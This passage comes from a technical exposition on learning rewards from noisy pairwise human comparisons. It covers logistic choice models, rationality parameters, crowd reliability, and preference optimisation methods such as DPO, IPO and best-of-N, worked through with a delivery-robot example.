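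Whether this is a flaw depends on how people judge routes. If they can estimate travel times to within about the same number of seconds on any trip, they should make more mistakes when the options are closer. If they notice proportional differences instead, a 5-second difference will be easy to notice on a 20-second trip but not on a ten-minute one, and no single β will fit both trips.

### Separating β from the weights

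The logistic formula contains only the product of β and the cost difference, so if all the weights are free, doubling them and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. No number of answers can then show whether a person has large weights and chooses noisily or has small weights and chooses precisely. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* by rescaling the rewards to a standard size after each round of fitting.

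A system that learns a reward without a fixed scale can therefore set β to 1 and adjust the size of the reward instead, which does not change the route it recommends. But if the system limits the size of the weights or favours small ones, a wrong β can change the result.

In the robot example, β and *w* can be separated because the weight of a second is fixed at 1. The chance of crossing is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ − w)))

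The logarithm of the odds is β(Δ − *w*), a straight line in Δ with slope β that crosses zero at Δ = *w*. Suppose the user lets the robot cross 27 per cent of the time when the detour takes 20 seconds, and 73 per cent when it takes 40. The log odds are −1 and 1, so they rise by 2 over 20 seconds. This gives β = 0.1 per second and *w* = 30 seconds.

Repeating a single query would not be enough to determine both the weight and β. A user who crosses 73 per cent of the time when the detour takes 40 seconds could have a weight of 30 and a β of 0.1, or a weight of 20 and a β of 0.05. The learner needs queries with detours of different lengths, and enough of them near the user's weight to produce some inconsistent answers, because if a single weight fits every answer, the best-fitting β is infinite.

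According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimating β requires a *calibration reward*, a known reward function that the person follows while answering. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) use one in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. For the delivery robot, a researcher could ask the user to choose as if crossing the zone were as bad as a 30-second delay. The user's errors would show how well they apply a given weight, though someone unsure of their own preferences might choose less consistently for themselves.

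### Noisy choices or changing preferences

Economists have compared three explanations for inconsistent choices. The first is a constant probability of error, or *tremble*. The second is noise in how a person with fixed preferences evaluates each option, as in the models of Thurstone and Luce. The third is that the preferences themselves vary, so that the user's weight is 25 on one occasion and 38 on another, and each choice is correct for the weight at that moment.

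With one zone and one crossing, varying weights can produce the same probabilities as noisy evaluation. If the user's weight follows a logistic distribution centred on 30 seconds with a scale of 10 seconds, the chance of crossing is the same as in the logistic model with β = 0.1.

The predictions differ when a route crosses the zone twice. If the total penalty is fixed at 60 seconds and the user's evaluation is as noisy as before, they refuse an 80-second detour 88 per cent of the time. If the weight itself varies, crossing twice also doubles the variation, so they refuse the detour only 73 per cent of the time.

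The logistic model and the model with varying weights differ even more when one option is worse in every respect. Suppose two routes break no rules and one takes 2 seconds longer. The logistic model with β = 0.1 predicts that the user will pick the slower route 45 per cent of the time. The model with varying weights predicts that the user will never pick it, since no weight makes it better. Most people shown the two times would surely choose the faster route. In experiments with gambles, people also choose clearly inferior options much less often than models with noise around a fixed utility predict.

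*A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compared the three explanations using two groups of 46 people, each of whom made 90 choices between gambles. The best-fitting model combined varying preferences with a tremble and used rank-dependent theory, in which the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability. Trembles became less frequent as people gained experience, so an error rate estimated from a user's first few answers may be too high for later ones.

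Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, assumed a constant error rate and used it to compare theories of what people value, across 23 data sets with several thousand choices. Their method uses information about which inconsistent answers people give, whereas earlier tests usually counted only the consistent ones. They found that expected utility, which averages the utility of the outcomes by their probabilities, fitted well when both gambles in a pair had the same possible outcomes and poorly when they did not. These results do not show that errors occur at a constant rate, because Harless and Camerer assumed a constant rate for every theory they tested.

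Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five noise models and concluded that the noise model may matter far more for predicting choices than whether one uses expected utility or rank-dependent utility. For a robot learner, this suggests testing alternatives to the logistic formula before adding more features to the cost function.

Robotics researchers still have a practical reason to prefer the logistic model, since it calculates each choice probability from a single cost difference. If the model instead lets preferences vary, the learner has to calculate how much of the distribution of weights favours each option, and learn the spread of that distribution as well as its centre.

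### When more risk aversion predicts more risk-taking

A more risk-averse person should choose a safe option more often. A model has this property, called *monotonicity*, if the probability of choosing an option always moves in the same direction as the preference parameter. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that standard random utility models can violate it for preferences about risk and delay.

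For example, suppose people can take $20 for certain or a gamble with equal chances of $5 and $50. Economists often measure risk aversion with a parameter *r*, where the utility of x dollars is ln x for *r* = 1, −1/x for *r* = 2 and −1/(2x²) for *r* = 3. The certain $20 has the higher expected utility in all three cases, by 0.235 for *r* = 1, 0.06 for *r* = 2 and 0.009 for *r* = 3. Under the logistic model with β = 10, these people take the safe option 91, 65 and 52 per cent of the time, so the most risk-averse person gambles most often.

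The reversal occurs because raising *r* also shrinks the utilities, while the noise stays the same size. This reversal can make the parameter impossible to identify from a choice rate. In the example, someone who takes the safe option 65 per cent of the time could have an *r* of 2 or about 0.67. In an empirical application, Apesteguia and Ballester found that standard estimates of risk aversion may be severely biased. They also proved that models in which the parameter itself varies are always monotone.

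Economists have not agreed to abandon random utility, and one response is titled *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model. A comment on Apesteguia and Ballester (2018)*. Another approach lets the noise depend on the options. Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, proposes "contextual utility", which divides the difference in utility by the range of utilities among the possible outcomes. In the example, with β = 5, the three people then take the safe option 62, 84 and 90 per cent of the time, which is the expected order. Wilcox found that this model explained and predicted choices at least as well as its rivals in one data set.

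The delivery robot does not have this problem, because raising *w* by one second always adds one second to the cost of crossing. A designer who instead learned how steeply a penalty rises near a pedestrian would need to check for the problem.

### Reliability that varies between people

If many people answer the queries, one β for everyone gives a careless worker the same influence as a careful one. Shejole and colleagues give each worker a reliability β_s between −1 and 1 and use

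chance of picking P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_s(r(P) − r(Q))))

where r(P) is the reward of P. A worker with β_s = 1 follows the ordinary logistic model, one with β_s = 0 answers at random, and one with a negative value tends to pick the worse option. The learner alternates between estimating the rewards with the reliabilities held fixed and estimating the reliabilities with the rewards held fixed. It gives more influence to workers whose answers agree with the ranking that emerges from everyone's answers.

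This doesn't require questions with known answers, but the learner needs some reason to believe that most workers are trying to answer correctly. Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the learner cannot tell from the answers alone whether most workers are honest or hostile.

An older method, Crowd-BT, assumes that each worker follows the logistic model with some probability and otherwise follows it with the rewards reversed. The two methods differ most on easy pairs. If the rewards differ by 10, a worker with β_s = 0.5 is right 99 per cent of the time. A Crowd-BT worker who reverses the rewards 20 per cent of the time is right only about 80 per cent of the time, however easy the pair. Crowd-BT therefore suits workers who sometimes misread the instructions, while a lower β_s suits those who find close comparisons difficult.

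Estimating each worker's reliability separately made little difference on real data that already had few bad workers. The method of Shejole and colleagues ordered 79.21 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01 per cent for the plain logistic model, on 250,249 comparisons in which workers said which of two faces looked older. The data set's creators had removed workers who failed on pairs with large age gaps. On 11,763 comparisons of the reading difficulty of passages, the method ordered 69.59 per cent correctly and the plain model 68.04, while Crowd-BT did best with 70.02. When the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44 per cent of all workers, the plain model's ranking deteriorated substantially, while rankings from the methods that estimated each worker's reliability deteriorated much less.

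Both tasks had correct answers, so disagreement was a sign of error. With preferences, a worker who disagrees may want something else. Simpson and Gurevych criticize earlier methods for ignoring these differences, and estimate both a consensus and how each person departs from it. If one of a warehouse's ten operators dislikes noise and the other nine do not, a model that estimates only each person's reliability would treat the one who dislikes noise as unreliable.

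Reliability can also vary from one answer to another. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability D that an answer reflects a cognitive bias, then set β to the logistic function of k(θ − D). θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how quickly β falls as D rises. They base D on the chosen response instead of the question, so that a person who avoids the bias on a misleading question keeps their full influence.

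Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger such biases, usually with three biased answers in the training data for each unbiased one. Models trained with the adjustment preferred the unbiased response more often than models trained without it. But most of the questions had a known best answer. A judge of route preferences would have to decide which of a user's choices reflect what the user wants, which is what the system is trying to learn.

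### Pairs that are too similar or too different

The logistic model predicts that choices become easier as the costs move apart, but two options can be so different that people struggle to compare them. For example, choosing between a short route through a loading dock and a long one past two offices may involve several trade-offs.

Researchers have studied this with *ideal-point models*, in which each item is a point in space and a person prefers items closer to their own ideal point. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, apply the logistic function to the difference in squared distance from the ideal, multiplied by a factor *k*. They consider three versions:

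- constant: k = k₀
- normalised: k = k₀ / (2D)
- decaying: k = k₀ exp(−2D)

where D is the distance between the two items. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, propose a different formula. They make the standard deviation of the noise for each item proportional to its squared distance from the person's ideal. If those squared distances are d_P and d_Q,

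chance of picking P = F((d_Q − d_P) / (σ₀√(d_P² + d_Q²)))

where F is a symmetric function such as the logistic and σ₀ sets the amount of noise.

Suppose the items, such as possible speeds for the robot, lie on a line, and the person's ideal is 0.5 units above the midpoint of each pair. The table shows the chance that the person picks the better item when k₀ = 1, σ₀ = 0.5 and F is logistic.

| Distance between items | Constant | Normalised | Decaying | Nadagouda and colleagues |
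|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 62% | 52% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 55% | 85% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% | 51% | 85% |
| 4 | 98% | 62% | 50% | 77% |

With normalised noise, only the distance from the ideal to the midpoint matters. Both the decaying version and the formula of Nadagouda and colleagues make choices most reliable at moderate distances. Their formula also avoids the problem of units, because multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the probability unchanged.

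Nadagouda and colleagues assume that people are most confident at moderate distances. A researcher could test this by repeating queries that have equal cost differences but different numbers of trade-offs, and seeing which queries lead people to reverse their answers more often.

### An "about equal" answer

A user who cannot choose between two routes could be allowed to say so. A random utility model can treat this answer less strictly than the deterministic model does, by assuming that people answer "about equal" when the difference they perceive is smaller than some threshold τ. With logistic noise,

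- chance of picking P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c(Q) − c(P) − τ)))
- chance of picking Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c(P) − c(Q) − τ)))
- chance of "about equal" = 1 minus the other two

With β = 0.1 and τ = 5 seconds, a user with a weight of 28 says "about equal" to a 28-second detour 24.5 per cent of the time. The figure is 24.3 per cent for a weight of 30 and 10.7 per cent for a weight of 48. An "about equal" answer is therefore evidence for weights near 28, but it does not rule out 30.

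Christiano and colleagues, who trained simulated robots using people's choices between short video clips, also let people rate two clips as equally good. They trained the reward model on these answers as if each clip had a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. This method needs no threshold, but it can't account for some people rating clips as equally good more readily than others do.

Some users will choose the option because they see no important difference between the routes, and others because the routes are too different to compare. The second group may care a great deal about the outcome, so Christiano and colleagues gave people a separate option for clips they could not compare and left those answers out of the data.

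### The effect of a wrong β

In the constant-error model, a learner that assumes the wrong accuracy still favours the correct side of each query in the long run. The logistic model does not guarantee this, because the learner uses the frequency of errors to estimate how far the weight is from the length of the detour.

Suppose the user has a weight of 30 and a true β of 0.1, and the learner keeps offering a 50-second detour. The user lets the robot cross 88 per cent of the time. With the correct β, this rate fits a weight of 30. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a cost difference of only 2 seconds and estimates *w* at 48. One that assumes β = 0.02 infers a difference of 100 seconds and estimates *w* at zero, the bottom of the range. More answers to the same query make both learners more confident in the wrong weight. If the learner offered 10-second detours as often as 50-second ones, the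 errors would balance and the best estimate would be 30 for any positive β.

Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when β is uncertain, because they found that setting it too high did more harm than setting it too low. In simulated grid worlds, they compared a default β of 1, the true β, and a β fitted to 20 calibration answers. After five answers about the unknown reward, the fitted β did about as well as the true one, and much better than the default when the simulated people were very noisy.

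They explain this with three mathematical results. The first is that a higher β makes the learner more confident. The second is that if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. They also claim that if the person always chooses correctly, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones for any finite β. This third result does not hold in general, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. For example, when the delivery robot's user correctly refuses a 50-second detour, a weight of zero fits the answer better under the logistic model than the true weight of 30. The advice to guess a low β therefore rests on the simulations and on the danger of overconfidence. When the 50-second query is repeated, a low guess does more harm than a high one.

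A low guess for β can also impair learning when the learner chooses between kinds of feedback. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, people were much more reliable at comparisons than at demonstrations. With the default β, the learner underestimated how much the comparisons would reveal. Learning improved considerably when the learner used the correct value to choose which kind of feedback to request.

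Their evidence from real people is limited. Seven users each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by adding slippery controls. It made no clear difference for comparisons, because users answered those almost perfectly.

A designer can reduce the damage from a high β by adding a constant chance of error. The *Survey* describes a version where people follow the logistic model in 90 per cent of cases and otherwise choose at random, so no answer has a probability below 5 per cent. With costs in seconds and β = 1, a mistaken choice of the 50-second detour then makes a weight of 30 about 19 times less likely than one of 70, instead of 485 million times. The learner can recover from that with a few more answers.

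Adjusting β cannot correct every mismatch. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and compared a learner that knew the kind with one that always assumed a logistic person with β = 10. Assuming the wrong kind impaired learning far more than any difference between the kinds did when the learner knew the right one.

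## What noisy choices reveal that consistent choices do not

A person's mistakes slow learning down, but under the logistic model they also show how strongly the person prefers one option to another. The larger the difference between two options, the less often the person picks the worse one, so the learner can estimate the difference from the error rate. The learner can't make this estimate from error rates if the person never makes mistakes.

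Suppose the delivery robot has only three routes, A, B and C, and the user always picks A over B, B over C and A over C. These answers show only the order of the routes. Costs of 10, 11 and 12 seconds fit them perfectly, and so do costs of 10, 11 and 500 seconds. Economists call information about order *ordinal* and information about the size of the gaps *cardinal*.

Suppose the user picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent of the time. In the logistic model with β = 1, the difference in cost between two options is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. This is ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 for A and B, and ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 for B and C. The difference in cost between B and C is about twice that between A and B.

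A robot that can simply take the best route needs to know only the order of the routes. The gaps between them matter when a system has to average outcomes or weigh them against something else. For example, a robot might have to choose between B and a plan that leads to A or C with equal probability. B is the better choice on average if the gap is 1 between A and B and 2 between B and C, but the plan is better if those gaps are reversed.

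Consistent answers can still reveal the size of a preference if the learner can vary the options by known amounts. A user with a weight *w* of 30 who never errs always takes a 29-second detour, and always lets the robot cross when the detour takes 31 seconds. Since the learner knows both detour times, these answers place *w* between 29 and 31. With three fixed routes, the learner cannot vary the detour time to narrow the range in this way.

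### From frequencies to strength of preference

The idea of measuring a distance by how reliably people can judge it goes back to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 built a scale of sensation from the smallest differences people can notice. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the term *Fechnerian* for models in which the chance of a choice depends only on the difference in utility. Applied to preferences, the argument needs four premises:

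1. A person has a stable probability of picking each option in a pair.
2. This probability depends only on the gap in value between the options, and rises with the gap.
3. The learner knows the formula that connects the gap to the probability.
4. The gap is the strength of the preference, meaning how much the person would lose by getting the other option.

If all of these hold, the frequencies give the strengths of preference, apart from the choice of unit.

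The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1958 that the learner does not need the formula if there are enough options. His main condition is that whenever a person picks A over B at least as often as C over D, they also pick A over C at least as often as B over D. If this holds and the options vary finely enough, there is a scale of value on which the person picks the higher of two options more often when the gap between them is larger. Only the zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary.

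With three options, the formula does affect what a learner infers. The table shows the inferences from the same frequencies, 73 and 88 per cent, under three assumptions about the random error in each option's value.

| Error in each value | Gap B–C divided by gap A–B | Predicted chance of A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (Thurstone's model) | 1.9 | 96.3% |
| Gumbel (logistic model) | 2.0 | 95.2% |
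| Exponential | 2.3 | 93.5% |

The learner could test these formulas by asking the user to compare A with C, but it would need well over a thousand answers to tell 96.3 per cent from 95.2.

Debreu's result guarantees that a scale exists, but not that it measures strength of preference. Choice frequencies may instead reflect how hard the options are to compare. Suppose route A takes 60 seconds, B follows the same path but takes 62, and C takes 50 but passes two offices. The user always picks A over B, because nothing favours B. They are torn about the offices, so they pick A over C 60 per cent of the time and B over C 59 per cent.

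No scale of value fits these answers. If B is better than C, the gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B, so the user should pick A over C at least as often as A over B. A learner that used only the choices between A and B would infer a very large gap from a difference of two seconds. The experiments with clearly inferior gambles suggest that the example is realistic.

Frequencies are even harder to interpret when they come from many people. If 73 per cent of annotators prefer one answer from a language model, each may hold their view firmly, in which case the figure measures how many annotators agree rather than how strongly they prefer it. The figure would be 100 per cent if all of them preferred the same answer, even slightly.

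Researchers disagree about whether there is a numerical reward to learn. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) makes the usual assumption that a fixed reward function determines the choice probabilities through the logistic model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that comparisons alone define any meaningful reward beyond the order they imply.

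An experiment could test the fourth premise by measuring strength of preference in another way. For each of several zones, a researcher could find how many seconds of detour a user considers as bad as having the delivery robot cross that zone. The researcher could then check whether the differences between these times match the gaps inferred from direct comparisons of the zones.

### Fitting the logistic model to error-free answers

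If the answers contain no contradictions, they cannot determine the cardinal scale that a learner tries to estimate when it fits the logistic model. Let the *margin* m be β times the difference between the fitted reward of the option the person chose and that of the option they rejected. The standard loss for one answer is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, log(1 + exp(−m)).

| Margin | Loss | Predicted chance of the opposite choice |
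|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.005% |

The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but never reaches zero. If some set of weights ranks every pair as the person did, doubling the weights doubles every margin and lowers the total loss. Doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite weights minimize it.

When the gap between two options is large, the choices of a person who makes errors reveal almost as little about its size as perfectly consistent choices do. With a gap of 10, the person picks the worse option about once in 22,000 answers. A hundred answers that all favor the better option are only about twice as likely with a gap of 10 as with a gap of 5, so they barely help distinguish the two. Sriraman and Block note that the number of comparisons needed to fit a logistic reward model can grow exponentially with the largest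 reward.

In practice, training stops and the weights are finite. For a single pair fitted by small steps of gradient descent, the margin grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps adds about 0.7. The size of the margin then depends on how long training ran.

### A penalty that loses its force

An inflated gap does particular harm in language-model training. Developers start from a model that already writes fluently and try to raise its reward without changing it too much. They maximise

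average reward − κ × (divergence from the original model)

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the original probability of an answer, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give the standard solution, which in this notation is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / κ)

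Suppose the original model gives answer P a probability of 10 per cent and answer Q the other 90 per cent, and the annotator prefers P. The table shows the new probability of P.

| Reward gap | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 15% | 11% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 94% | 23% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.96% |

For any fixed gap, a larger κ keeps the new model closer to the original. But as the gap grows without limit, P approaches 100 per cent for every κ.

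Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identified this problem in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. DPO trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Let h be the increase in the log odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the original model. DPO treats κh as the reward gap, so its loss is log(1 + exp(−κh)). If P wins every comparison, this loss keeps falling as h increases, so the best fit gives Q a probability of zero for any positive κ.

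Such data often look perfectly consistent because developers often collect only one answer to each pair. A pair that would split annotators evenly then looks the same as one on which they would all agree. Training a separate reward model gives some protection if the training stops while the rewards are still moderate, because κ can then have its intended effect.

### Remedies that set the gap by assumption

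Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the reward in the objective with a function of the probability that one answer beats another. Standard training corresponds to using the log odds, which become infinite as the probability approaches one. Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed one. Its loss for each comparison is

(h − 1/(2κ))²

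The loss is smallest at a finite h, so κ has an effect again. In the example, even if P wins every comparison, it ends at 23 per cent with κ = 0.5 and at 94 per cent with κ = 0.1.

But IPO does not recover the missing cardinal information. If the user's three choices among A, B and C are perfectly consistent, and the learner sees each pair equally often, the best fit makes the gap between A and B equal to the gap between B and C. This equality is a convention, since the answers are compatible with gaps of any size. When choices are noisy, a pair fitted on its own has a gap of h = (2p − 1)/(2κ), where p is the frequency with which the preferred option wins. For two pairs with frequencies of 73 and 88 per cent, the larger gap is 1.65 times the smaller, whereas in the logistic model it is twice the smaller.

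*Label smoothing* keeps the logistic loss but treats each recorded choice as wrong with probability ε. The loss becomes

(1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−m)) + ε log(1 + exp(m))

and is smallest at m = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1. *Regularisation* adds a charge for large weights. For a single weight *w* with loss log(1 + exp(−w)) + λw², the best fit is about 2.8 for λ = 0.01 and 4.7 for λ = 0.001. With error-free answers, then, the designer determines the size of the gap by choosing κ, ε or λ. Mikkola and colleagues found regularisation important for sensible results, but warn that the wrong amount distorts the estimate, because fitting by maximum likelihood struggles to determine the overall scale.

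Near-certain preferences can also make other predictions unstable, a problem that Xu and Kankanhalli studied in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024). If A and C each beat B 99 per cent of the time, the logistic model predicts that A will beat C half the time. If A instead beats B 99.9 per cent of the time, the prediction rises to 91 per cent. This 0.9-point change raises the prediction by 41 points, but the same change would raise it by only 0.9 points if both frequencies started at 50 per cent. Few datasets could distinguish 99 from 99.9 per cent for a single pair.

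Early evidence suggests that a finite target for h is not enough to preserve the original model's abilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) compared methods after training on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons about helpful and harmless answers, and found significant declines for both DPO and IPO on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. The DPO and IPO losses depend only on answers in the comparison data, which contain little information about how the model should handle a mathematics problem. The paper's proposed method adds a separate penalty for departing from the original model, and the model trained with it kept its scores.

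A system can also avoid relying on the size of the gaps between rewards. *Best-of-N* draws N answers from the original model and returns the one with the highest learned reward, so multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change which answer it returns. Sriraman and Block judge this method by its *win rate*, the share of comparisons its answer wins against another answer, with ties counting half. They prove that with a suitable N the method is optimal by this measure if the learned reward ranks most pairs of typical answers correctly. If N is too large, the method can still select answers that the reward model overrates, so they also propose a version that penalises answers the original model was unlikely to give.

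Their result does not extend to average reward. They show that a learned reward can rank pairs well and still lead to a large loss in average true reward. This could happen if the learned reward misranks a rare answer that is far better than the rest, because the error affects few comparisons but loses a lot of true reward. A developer who cares about the size of such losses still needs cardinal information.

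### Learning from pairs that the learner did not choose

Whether consistent answers reveal the weights depends heavily on the pairs being compared. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) model utility as a weighted sum of *m* features. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, with higher values better, and the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. A *passive* learner receives pairs from a source it does not control, while an *active* learner constructs its own. The goal may be to predict which option in a new pair has the higher true utility, or to recover the weights themselves.

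Ge and colleagues call learning *efficient* if the number of answers needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and the required accuracy and confidence.

| Aim | Passive, no noise | Passive, logistic noise | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict new choices | Efficient | Not efficient in the worst case; efficient if pairs are well spread | Efficient |
| Recover the weights | Impossible in the worst case | Efficient if pairs vary enough in every direction | Efficient with or without noise |

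Without noise, the learner needs on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε answers to predict choices, where ε is the share of new pairs it may get wrong and δ is the chance that it exceeds that share. It only has to find weights that give nearly the same predictions as the true ones.

The worst case for noisy prediction is a source that keeps supplying the same pair of almost identical options. In the logistic model and in Thurstone's, a person picks the better one with probability ½ + t, where t is small. For a target error of ε, Ge and colleagues choose a pair so close that t is at most exp(−1/ε), which is about 0.00005 when ε = 0.1. They conclude that the learner needs at least on the order of 1/t answers, or about 22,000 in this example. A reliable majority vote would take on the order of 1/t² answers, or nearly 500 million.

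In this worst case, the user loses almost no value from the learner's mistakes. The measure of error counts a wrong prediction between two nearly identical routes as a full mistake, although the user would barely notice the difference. The proof also does not apply to the constant-error model, in which answers to near ties are as reliable as any others. Ge and colleagues cite efficient algorithms for that kind of noise, and they prove that prediction is also efficient under logistic or normal noise if the source spreads its pairs out enough that near ties are uncommon.

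Recovering the weights can also fail when one option in every pair is better on every feature. Everyone who answers without error picks that option, whatever their weights. A user who cares only about the first feature and one who cares only about the second therefore give identical answers, however many pairs they compare. Their weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.7 away from one of them.

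Noise can remove this obstacle. Suppose the better option leads by 0.5 on the first feature and by 0.2 on the second. Under the logistic model with β = 1, the first user picks it 62 per cent of the time and the second user 55 per cent. A few hundred answers would tell the two users apart, which no number of error-free answers could do. More generally, if the pairs vary enough in every direction, the error in the fitted weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where *n* is the number of answers.

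The extra information from noisy choices depends entirely on the formula for choice probabilities, which is least plausible when one option is better in every respect. In this setting the utility gap can never exceed 1, so with β = 1 the model predicts that a person will choose the better option at most 73 per cent of the time. No set of weights fits someone who chooses it 99 per cent of the time.

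An active learner can avoid such pairs by constructing pairs that involve a trade-off. Without noise, Ge and colleagues' algorithm halves the range of possible weights along one direction at a time, much as the robot's learner halves the range of *w*. With five features, the algorithm gets within 0.01 of the true weights after about 30 answers.

When answers are noisy, the algorithm asks each query many times. It follows the majority if there is a clear one, and otherwise infers that the true weights lie close to the boundary. The number of answers needed grows with 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the accuracy of answers when the weights are only just far enough from the boundary to matter. Under the logistic model with five features, this factor alone is about 6,400 for a target distance of 0.1 and 640,000 for 0.01. Learning is still efficient in the mathematical sense, but it requires far too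 many answers from a human user.

Substituting the logistic formula into this bound gives a number of answers that grows with the inverse square of the target distance. A passive learner with sufficiently varied pairs has the same rate, although the paper claims a larger advantage for active learning. So if people follow the logistic model, choosing the pairs helps mainly by letting the learner avoid uninformative ones.

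### Experiments with noisy and noiseless labels

Aouad and colleagues tested how much label noise affects the reward that a language model can gain. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the annotators, so its scores were treated as the true rewards. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and split them into 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in all. In the noiseless version, the answer with the higher score always won. In the noisy version, they drew each label once from the logistic model, which reversed 33.6 per cent of the labels, about three times the error rate implied by the repeated gambles.

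They then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to select the best of N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For each trained model, they recorded the highest average true reward across the values of N. These peaks closely followed the curve a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The curve rises slowly, since this 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

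The pattern held when noise was added. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peaks without noise and 95.1 per cent with it. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 98.9 and 96.3 per cent. A close fit shows that the results follow a curve of this shape, but it does not show that the noisy curve is as high as the noiseless one. With noisy labels, a curve in log M fitted the smallest model's peaks slightly better, explaining 95.4 per cent of the variation.

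Their theory gives a reason why noise need not change the trend. In it, each answer in a set is compared with every other and scored by its share of wins. As the set grows, random reversals average out, and the highest-scoring answer comes close to the true best. In the experiment, each answer appeared in only one pair, so the reward model had to average over similar answers instead. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy data may need more comparisons before the predicted pattern becomes clear.

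The experiment does not test the problem that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified. Best-of-N is unaffected by the size of the reward gaps. The researchers also tried a method that does depend on the gaps, reweighting answers by the exponential of their learned reward, but they varied the strength of the penalty and again recorded the best result. If noiseless labels had made every gap ten times too large, a penalty ten times stronger would have corrected the error, but a developer who cannot see the true reward does not know which penalty to pick.

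Cardinal information matters more directly in the density-estimation study by Mikkola and colleagues. They ask an expert which of two possibilities, such as two settings for a computer program, is more likely, and use the answers to reconstruct the probability the expert gives to each. Error-free answers would show which settings the expert thinks are more likely, but not how much more likely.

Noisy answers reveal how much likelier the expert considers one setting than another only if the learner knows how noisy the answers are. The model applies the logistic formula to the difference in log probability, divided by a noise level *s*. If the expert considers one setting twice as likely as another and *s* is 0.78, the expert picks the likelier one 71 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes an *s* of 1.56 will conclude from the same frequency that the expert considers that setting four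 times as likely. Mikkola and colleagues state that exact recovery requires both the correct family of noise and the correct level.

One experiment tested the effect of wrong noise assumptions. The simulated experts had Gumbel, normal or exponential noise at four levels, while the learner always assumed Gumbel noise with *s* = 0.78. The table shows the average error over ten runs for three two-dimensional shapes when the experts' noise was also Gumbel. The error is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn the estimate into the true distribution.

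| True distribution | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.78 (as assumed) | *s* = 1 | *s* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crescent | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Two crescents | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Ring | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Nearly error-free answers were not clearly better than moderately noisy ones. For two crescents and the ring, the average error was higher at *s* = 0.1 than at the assumed noise level, though ten runs are too few to rule out chance. Much noisier answers clearly increased the error for one crescent.

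The wrong family of noise had little consistent effect on the errors. With normal noise and *s* = 0.78, the errors were 0.32, 0.35 and 0.43, lower than with the correct family for both crescent shapes. Normal noise also has a smaller spread than Gumbel noise at the same *s*, so the experts with normal noise were more consistent. Mikkola and colleagues call their method relatively robust to both kinds of mismatch. At *s* = 0.1, a learner that relied fully on its assumed noise level would make every difference in log probability almost eight times too large, so regularisation probably reduced the resulting error.

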